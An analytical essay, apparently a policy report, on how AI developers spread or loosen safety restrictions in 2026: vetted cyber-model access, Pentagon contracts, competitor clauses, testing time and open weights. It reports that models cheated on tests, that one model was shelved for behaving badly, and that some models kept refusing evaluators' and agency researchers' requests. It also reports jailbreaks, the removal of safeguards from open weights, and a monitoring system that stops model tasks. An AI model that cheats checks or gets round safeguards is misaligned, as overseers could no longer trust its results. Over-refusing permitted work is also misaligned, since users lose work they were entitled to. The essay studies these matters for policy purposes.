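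Restrictions on particular functions lasted and sometimes got stricter. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still limited the newest Mythos model to vetted organisations, although Fable 5.2, the filtered version of the same model, was public. OpenAI blocked more hacking requests in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI admitted this would hamper some legitimate research and make the new models less useful for permitted security work. The admission suggests that OpenAI was not concerned only with sales.

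### Why developers accepted the limits

Government pressure probably explains the later restrictions better than the first ones. In an order dated 2 June, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The scheme is voluntary, and a classified test of hacking ability determines which models it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already restricted their models before the order. But they may have done so to prevent regulation, since The Decoder reported around the launch of GPT-5.5-Cyber that the White House was considering rules for such releases.

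The order is written on the assumption that trusted partners get a model before the public does, so it may have helped turn Anthropic's improvisation into a normal procedure. Google took part in the government's review before releasing Argon widely. But Semafor reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the details of its assessment framework, so outsiders can't tell how much of a delay a developer chose and how much the government asked for.

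Ten days after the order, the government also used compulsion. On 12 June, after reports of a way around Fable 5's filters, it issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the technique exposed only minor, known flaws and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Even if Anthropic was right, the episode gave every developer a reason to fear a public release that went wrong.

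It also showed an advantage of vetted access, which is that a developer that knows its customers can comply with an order based on nationality without shutting everyone out. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

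Vetting may also reduce legal liability. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires background checks on applicants, bans reselling access and obliges customers to track which employees use the model. If a customer's employee misused it, Google could point to these terms in court. Companies rarely give liability as a reason, and none of these developers did.

Developers can also sell restricted access. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Google offers Fairwind to selected cloud customers and directs applicants to their cloud account team, so the programme may bring in other business. Google Cloud also offered Mythos Preview to some of its customers, so a rival earned money from access that Anthropic had restricted.

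However, the prices are not evidence that Anthropic restricted the model to charge more for it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and by November vetted users could buy Mythos 5.2 for $8 and $40, the same prices OpenAI charged any developer for GPT-6.2 Astra. Sales to vetted users seem to have reduced the cost of the restriction without being the reason for it.

Restricting a model is also good advertising, because a model that a company calls too dangerous for the public sounds impressive. The press treated later restricted models as answers to Mythos. For example, Tolomia (2026), in *Google is launching three new AI models, including a security tool*, presented Google's cyber model as a rival to Anthropic's. The publicity could explain why competitors wanted a restricted product of their own, but not why OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.2 was less useful for security work or why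 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for behaving badly.

A developer short of computing would lose few sales by withholding a model, because it wouldn't have the chips to serve many more customers. The high price of Mythos Preview is consistent with such a shortage, since the model may have been expensive to run. But by 12 June, Anthropic was describing Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If computing was the main obstacle in April, Anthropic had largely overcome it within nine weeks, perhaps by making the later model cheaper to run.

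The benefit to defenders is the best documented of the stated reasons. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first two months. R&D World reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. These results also gave Anthropic a reward that OpenAI never got for GPT-2, because customers and governments could see what the delay had achieved. Most of the numbers come from Anthropic and its partners, but a software company has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own products.

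### When others reach the same capability

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and testing suggested that it was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview restricted for another seven weeks, although its handling of the first Claude in 2022 might have led one to expect that it would lift the restriction as soon as a rival appeared.

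Anthropic's restriction still protected people because the public version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused the riskiest hacking requests. If OpenAI had sold the same ability without limits, Anthropic would have been giving up revenue for very little public benefit.

Open-weight developers may soon put restrictions under that kind of pressure, since they can't restrict a model once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. If that lag applied to hacking ability, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been available around July 2026.

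Anthropic's estimate of the wait was longer than Epoch AI's. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Epoch AI's estimate instead covers general ability across many tests, and an open-weight model can match a closed one on those tests while being worse at hacking. Anthropic also had an interest in a long estimate, because it made the restriction look more useful.

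On either estimate, withholding a model gives defenders a head start of months, and its value depends on how they use it. Anthropic says that progress is now limited by how fast people can check, report and repair flaws, rather than by how fast flaws are found. It also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, at most 0.2% of that number. More people benefit than this share suggests, because one repair to a widely used browser protects everyone who installs the update. But a hospital running old software is not protected until somebody updates its machines.

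Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, a developer that still blocks hacking requests mainly inconveniences honest customers, who can switch to the open model. Commercial pressure would then favour looser limits. The developer might still keep some limits because it doesn't want attackers using its service and because its own model may be more capable than the open one by then. A new restriction would give defenders another few months.

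### The conditions for spread

The restrictions spread in 2026 under unusually favourable conditions. Developers could separate most hacking requests from ordinary work, so they could block the dangerous requests and keep selling the rest. Security companies and governments were willing to be vetted and to pay. The danger was also easy to demonstrate, since a newly discovered flaw in a popular browser is more convincing than the warnings about fake news were in 2019. The few developers with comparable hacking ability were all restricting it to some degree, which kept D small for each.

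Other dangerous abilities are harder to separate from ordinary uses. Self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI, relies largely on the skills of a good programmer, so a developer can't block it without ruining the product for many of its best customers. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public that met its "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI still sold the model, but increased its internal monitoring, including with a system called Control Room that can stop a model's tasks. Anthropic tried to restrict the use of Fable 5 for building better AI, which led to complaints and an apology.

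A danger of that kind would require the developer to withhold the whole model, which would cost closer to $10 billion a year than $0.2 billion. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes do this for a few weeks, especially when it has another strong model on sale and expects to fix the problem. No rival withheld a comparable model in response.

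## How restrictions are loosened one company after another

Developers could restrict hacking ability in 2026 partly because their closest rivals were doing the same. This dependence on rivals can also lead companies to loosen restrictions. When one company drops a limit, those that keep it start losing business to that company. They can also drop it with less embarrassment, because the first company has already taken most of the criticism.

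Suppose four developers refuse military work, and each would gain 20 by accepting it. The first to accept would lose 30 in goodwill, the second 15, the third 8 and the fourth 4, so nobody wants to go first. Then one developer gets an offer worth 35 and accepts it. The other three follow, even though their own offers are still worth only 20.

Now suppose the government offers 35 to all four. They all accept, perhaps on the same dates as before, but each would have accepted even if the others had refused. An outsider would struggle to tell imitation from a common cause like this offer. Imitation is more likely if a company's own circumstances haven't changed, and if it moves after a rival, accepts similar terms or cites the rival to defend its decision. A common cause is more likely if several companies move too close together in time to have reacted to each other.

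### Military work in 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. It was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

On 4 November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its usage policy's ban on military use. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would work with Amazon and Palantir, a data analysis company, to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Anthropic could hardly have negotiated that deal in three days, and it had already begun making exceptions to its usage policy for government agencies by June. Both announcements came within two weeks of a White House memorandum directing national security agencies to use more AI, so the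 two companies' decisions look much more like responses to a common cause than like imitation. In December, OpenAI agreed to work on anti-drone systems with the weapons maker Anduril.

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google had adopted the list in 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In 2025, its executives argued that democracies should lead the global competition over AI. They meant competition between countries rather than companies, but OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all working with the military by then, so Google had less reason to fear being singled out.

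That summer, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI within about a month, worth up to $200 million each. The shared customer, timing and maximum value again suggest that government demand was the main cause.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never allowed mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). In early 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi calls this language highly unusual for a contract.

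On 26 February, Amodei refused. He argued that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current models too unreliable to control them.

The department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that Amodei said no American company had ever received. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

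OpenAI reached its own agreement the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract terms that let the department use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. On 2 March, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with data bought from companies. It also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

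In April, Google signed a classified deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google cannot veto particular uses and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement, as reported |
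|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad use with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, even if legal | No deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with bought data | Advisory limit on mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | None where law or policy requires human control | Advisory limit on weapons without proper human oversight |
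| Safety filters | Not stated | OpenAI controls them | Google adjusts them on request |

OpenAI argues that its agreement protects people better than Anthropic's original contract did. The models run only in the cloud, so the department can't install them on a drone. OpenAI also runs its own filters, and its staff with security clearances are involved in the work. It says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood when it was signed, so a later government could not widen the permitted uses by changing those laws.

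These controls may well matter more than the wording of a ban, but the published wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. Outsiders can't check how well the controls work on classified networks. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Defense Department had released no meaningful information about the limits in its contracts.

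### Imitation or a common customer?

On 1 May, the department announced more agreements to put AI on its classified networks, none of them with Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW counted seven companies, and Warren's office counted eight by including Oracle.

The department made the same demand of every developer, so its policy was a common cause of the loosening. But competition made the demand much harder to resist. If no other leading developer had been willing to supply the department, it would have had to accept Anthropic's two exceptions or manage without the best models. Because rivals were willing, it could replace Claude. By September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

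OpenAI's agreement weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, but OpenAI was not simply abandoning a limit to keep up. It had previously stayed out of classified work because it thought its safeguards were not ready. It also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, tried to settle Anthropic's dispute and opposed the supply chain designation.

Some evidence suggests that later companies suffered less damage to their reputations. After OpenAI's deal, angry users switched to Anthropic and pushed the Claude app to first place in the App Store, The Decoder reported. In response to the criticism, OpenAI published details of the contract, answered questions online, and added stronger limits on surveillance within days.

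Google signed its Pentagon deal the day after receiving a protest letter from more than 580 employees, according to The Next Web. The protest was much smaller than the one in 2018, but employees may also have become more afraid of losing their jobs. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was proud to join "a broad consortium of leading AI labs". Google used its rivals' decisions to defend its own, though it might have signed without them.

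This sequence of changes is therefore moderately good evidence that competition makes a restriction harder to keep, but weak evidence that one company's change caused the next, especially before 2026. Government demand explains most of the timing, and nobody outside the companies knows which deals they would have refused if their competitors had kept their restrictions.

### What Anthropic's refusal cost

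The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut in November, and the contract was worth at most $200 million, about a quarter of 1% of that. Amodei says the company had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a decision in line with American policy.

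The designation made the refusal much more expensive, because it also stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business. No court has confirmed that figure, and Anthropic has a reason to estimate high while it is suing. Its chief executive stressed in March that the vast majority of customers were unaffected (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

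The government made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the first. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's public statements.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind this designation defines a supply chain risk more broadly, covering sabotage or manipulation by "any person" instead of only by an adversary. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic couldn't reach the model after delivery. The majority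 attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The government also claimed that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate Claude's terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

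The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

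If the September ruling stands, the government could treat a developer's restriction on military use, or its model's trained tendency to refuse some requests, as a reason to exclude the developer from other companies' contracts as well as its own. That would increase D for any developer considering a similar limit, even if its rivals did nothing new.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Developers loosened most of their military limits by editing a usage policy or signing a new contract. Some developers instead state in advance, in their safety frameworks, how a rival's behaviour could change their own safeguards.

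A footnote to the pause pledge in Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed exceptions only in extreme emergencies. Its example, which GovAI quotes, was "a clearly bad actor" whose reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe. AI also had to be useful in stopping that actor. The 2024 version allowed an exception if a rival "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without "equivalent" safeguards, so a competitor that was merely less careful could be enough. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate the risk.

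OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, in a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this. It can then lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, it tells the public, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

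Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contained a looser clause about competitors, under which the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, had no separate clause about competitors, but its highest risk threshold covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model might not meet that threshold.

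| Policy | What a rival does | What the company may or must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scales so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its restrictions | AI must help in the defence |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Reaches, or is about to reach, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Presses the American government for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Does not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own | None stated in the clause |
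| Meta, February 2025 | Already offers a model that enables the same attack | May treat its own model as below the highest threshold | None specific to rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Confirms the facts, tells the public, adds no meaningful risk, stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Uses a significantly better safeguard | Must make a significant effort to match it | Cost or effort must be no higher than the rival's |

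OpenAI's clause is the strictest of those that allow weaker safeguards, but it still lets the least careful capable developer influence everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a reckless rival's rate 30. The clause could let OpenAI lower its safeguards to 31, and another company with the same clause could then do the same. OpenAI's condition that the change add no meaningful risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met.

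The argument behind such clauses also works better for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second unfiltered model adds fairly little danger. But with accidents, each poorly controlled model adds to the risk. If each has a 2% chance of escaping its developer in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 4%. A rival's carelessness is therefore no reason for a developer to control its own model less carefully.

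Anthropic's current clause works in the opposite direction. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable cost, the "general upleveling" section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", though Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so. GovAI thinks the clause supports a race to the top and urges other companies to copy it. But because of the cost condition, the clause mainly covers practices that competition could probably spread anyway. A developer could refuse an expensive safeguard by arguing that its own costs would be higher.

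The new policy still lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to a danger that other developers' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to continue, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report. If the industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. These are better safeguards against abuse than a footnote, but all of them except the published report operate inside the company.

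No developer appears to have publicly invoked a downward clause, but rivals' behaviour may still have had an effect. When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, it cited competition but did not use the escape clause. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that can rewrite its whole policy has little need to prove that a clause's conditions apply.

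There is no public sign that the upward clause has changed what Anthropic does either. Outsiders might not notice if it had, though, because Anthropic could adopt a rival's safeguard without mentioning the clause.

### Less time to test

Competition can also lead developers to shorten testing, which they can do without changing any published policy. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had limited safety tests for GPT-4o to about a week. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference.

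In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation could explain part of the shorter testing time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but people still need time to find dangers that nobody has written a test for.

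Frequent releases make long tests harder to schedule. At the 2026 pace of one new frontier model about every 49 days, three successors would come out before a six-month round of tests ended. A developer can start testing during training or reuse results from a similar model, so total testing effort may have fallen less than the time available before release.

The best evidence of shorter tests concerns OpenAI alone. It supports the claim that competition can weaken a practice, but it doesn't show the change spreading from one developer to another. Outsiders can rarely check how long developers spend on testing, so rivals may have shortened their tests without anyone reporting it. Legal pressure may now discourage shorter tests. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's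 *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Limits that held

Google turned down some military work even after removing the weapons ban from its principles. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. The withdrawal became public only in April, on the day the company's classified deal was reported, so Google did not withdraw for publicity. It was willing to sell general access to its models but not to build that weapon. The Next Web doubts that this distinction matters much on classified networks, where Google can't easily see what the military does with a general model.

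OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, which no government had asked for, is a clearer case of loosening that stalled. In July 2025, xAI introduced a sexualised companion character in its Grok app. In October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date and later postponed the feature again. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns.

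OpenAI had a commercial reason to follow xAI, and xAI had already taken the first criticism, so if the cascade in the earlier example were repeated, OpenAI would go ahead. But xAI's example probably gave OpenAI little protection from criticism. Saying that xAI already does something is unlikely to reassure a worried parent or investor, whereas Google could point to a group of well-known companies when it defended its Pentagon deal.

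## Practices a developer's business model rules out

Some safety practices fail to spread because a company would have to sell a different product to adopt them. OpenAI could shelve erotica in ChatGPT because it controls the servers ChatGPT runs on. A developer that publishes a model's weights can forbid a use in the licence, but it can't see who breaks the rule or stop them.

The earlier inequality counts staff, equipment, computing and delay as direct costs. A company whose product is a set of downloadable weights would also have to stop offering that product in order to monitor every user, and no likely amount of praise would make up for the loss.

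The table compares what developers can do after a model's release under five business models.

| Business model | Monitor use | Ban a user | Update filters or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access through the developer's servers | Yes, unless it has promised not to keep the data | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | Only on a copy it hosts itself | Only from that copy | Only on that copy |
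| Free consumer product funded by advertising | Yes | Yes, but the user can open another free account | Yes |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Depends on the contract | Often through the cloud provider | Usually, with the provider's help |
| Private deployment for a government | Only as far as the customer allows | Rarely, since the government picks the users | Only with the customer's agreement |

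Developers can publish a framework, test a model before release and train it to refuse dangerous requests under all five.

Advertising discourages some safety practices but does not prevent them. A free product funded by ads earns more when more people use it for longer, and identity checks, age checks and limits on long conversations all reduce use. However, advertisers also give the developer a reason to filter violent or sexual content, because few want their brand next to it.

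When a developer's model is resold or used by a government, the safety practices the developer can apply depend largely on the contract. A cloud provider that resells a model may be the only company that knows who the customer is. Google's Fairwind programme avoids a similar problem by banning resale. In their Pentagon deals, OpenAI kept control of its filters, while Google reportedly gave up some control over its own.

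### What a developer loses by publishing weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the misuse filter. The only safeguards that come with the download are those trained into the weights, and users can change the weights.

In an investigation republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. In tests with Alice, an AI safety group, altered models, including a version of Google's Gemma 3, responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

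The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He had also removed the safeguards from the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and many of the downloads probably had nothing to do with weapons. A model's answer to a forbidden question may add little to what is in a reference book. But the tests show that someone with little skill can quickly remove the safeguards.

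Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that it rigorously tests its own before launch. A developer can use tests to decide whether to release a model, but not to protect it afterwards.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, whose researchers graded the safety frameworks, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI judged that GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months on such tasks. SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on Claude because the model kept refusing.

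The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2 slightly more favourably. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, but they blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models' safeguards did. The two groups probably used different biology tests.

In October, the security firm Irregular tested the successor, GLM-5.3, using Z.ai's unmodified weights. The model refused none of 13 simulated attack scenarios and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

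A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, so Z.ai's business model doesn't explain these results. Reflection, another open-weight developer, did so with its first open-weight model, Beam. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection also had outside firms, including Irregular, test the model before release. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although it had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, when it was called Zhipu AI.

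Open weights weaken a developer's motive for refusal training. Reflection's Beam failed to comply with 18.5% of the harmless requests, though these may have been chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Reflection still has to annoy some honest users for a safeguard that others can remove, while a closed developer that annoys its customers in the same way gets more protection.

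A closed developer may also not use the practices available to it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, includes a task called Screening Evasion. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it on every attempt, but Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely refused anything in the benchmark, much like the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. The Next Web reported that the research group FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google and xAI can fix these vulnerabilities on their servers, whereas Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

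An open-weight developer can also delay a release. In August, Z.ai postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. This is some evidence that restricted release can spread to open-weight developers, but Z.ai could no longer restrict access to the model once it had published the weights. Anthropic later got around GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

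### Replies from the open side

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of relying on refusals. OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data for its open GPT-OSS models, so a user who strips out the refusals would get less dangerous information. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that the gaps could make a model "naive", so that it fails to notice when someone is using it for harm. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens more easily than it can separate hacking skill from programming skill.

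Another approach is to train the weights so that later changes can't easily undo the safeguards, but this doesn't yet work reliably. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study with FAR.AI of 21 popular open-weight models. The researchers could tamper with all 21 and found weaknesses in even the best protections available.

Other companies can take over some of the control that the developer gives up. Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters, so at half a byte each, its weights alone take up about 250 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Many people who use the largest open-weight models therefore rent servers, and the companies that own those servers could monitor customers or ban them. This wouldn't stop a well-funded group with its own hardware, or people who run smaller models on their own computers.

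Open weights also allow wider scrutiny. Irregular could test the same GLM-5.3 that everyone else had, whereas testing a closed model without its filters usually requires the developer's cooperation. Outsiders therefore have an excellent chance of finding out how well a developer trained an open-weight model to refuse. Z.ai's results suggest that this scrutiny isn't enough to make a developer train its models to refuse well when customers don't reward refusals.

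The political argument for open weights is that a few companies shouldn't decide who gets powerful tools. Anthropic, for example, chose the roughly 200 organisations that had Mythos Preview in June. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as criminal groups can.

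How much the missing controls matter depends on what the model can do. In July, American and British government testers gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 41 hacking tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so an average of 20 times with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 is more worrying, because Anthropic reported in September that the model developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, though Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

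*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a risk assessment, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, determines how openly a developer releases each model. Developers could keep publishing weights that pose little danger, but a company whose whole business depends on open weights would have to find another way to earn money from its most capable models. Gan's finding that full, immediate publication would slow a race offers such a company little help, because Gan assumes that developers publish their research as well as their models.

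### Monitoring and customers' privacy

A developer with full control of its servers may still have promised not to look at customers' prompts and the model's answers. Business customers send models their contracts, source code and patients' records, so some developers offer zero-retention terms, under which they delete prompts and answers once the model has responded.

A filter can still work under zero retention, because it checks each exchange as it happens and doesn't need to store it. But it can miss misuse spread over many exchanges. Suppose a person divides a dangerous project into 30 questions and asks them over two weeks from several accounts. Each question looks like ordinary chemistry, so the filter lets it through. An investigator who read all 30 together might recognise the project, but the developer hasn't kept them.

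The developer could keep only the exchanges that its filter flags, but in this example it flags none. It could store a risk score for each account and delete the text, which would reveal less about customers but also leave an investigator with less evidence. Or it could require customers to keep and search the records themselves, which a bank would probably do properly but an attacker's front company would not. A thief who uses an honest customer's stolen login details also gets that customer's privacy terms.

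With vetted access, a developer checks who its users are and relies less on monitoring what they do. If it has verified a hospital's identity and purpose, for example, it has less need to read the hospital's queries. This suits large organisations better than individuals, who may have no employer to vouch for them.

Competition makes the promise harder to withdraw. Customers who object to monitoring can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that the developer of such a model has no idea how they use it. A closed developer that keeps more data to catch a few dangerous users may therefore lose some honest customers, and perhaps the dangerous ones, to a model that nobody monitors.

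### Meta's changes of model

Meta released its Llama models with open weights, switched to a closed model with Muse Spark in April 2026, and then published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

With Muse Spark, Meta gained the ability to monitor users, ban accounts, update filters and withdraw the model, but it does not have that control over downloaded copies of Muse Glimmer. Meta could always adopt safety practices that don't depend on a server. It published its first safety framework in February 2025, when its main models were still open. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses open models before release and holds back any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards.

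The same framework protects people less when the model is open. If pre-release tests miss a dangerous ability in a closed model, Meta might notice it from the way people use the model and withdraw it. Meta can't recall the copies of an open model that people have downloaded, so a careful company would need stricter thresholds or better tests for its open releases.

Meta's case suggests that business models can change faster than safety practices spread. Meta moved from open to closed weights and partly back in about four months, but took more than four times as long to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. However, Meta may have closed Muse Spark to charge for access or keep its methods from rivals. The added control over misuse would then be a by-product that Meta could give up again whenever open weights looked more profitable.

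### Who can afford restraint

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so delaying a model threatens them less than it threatens a company that sells little besides its models. In the earlier example, a six-week delay deferred about $1.15 billion. That is 0.3% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $400 billion, but 2.9% for one that earns $40 billion and may need to persuade investors to cover its losses.

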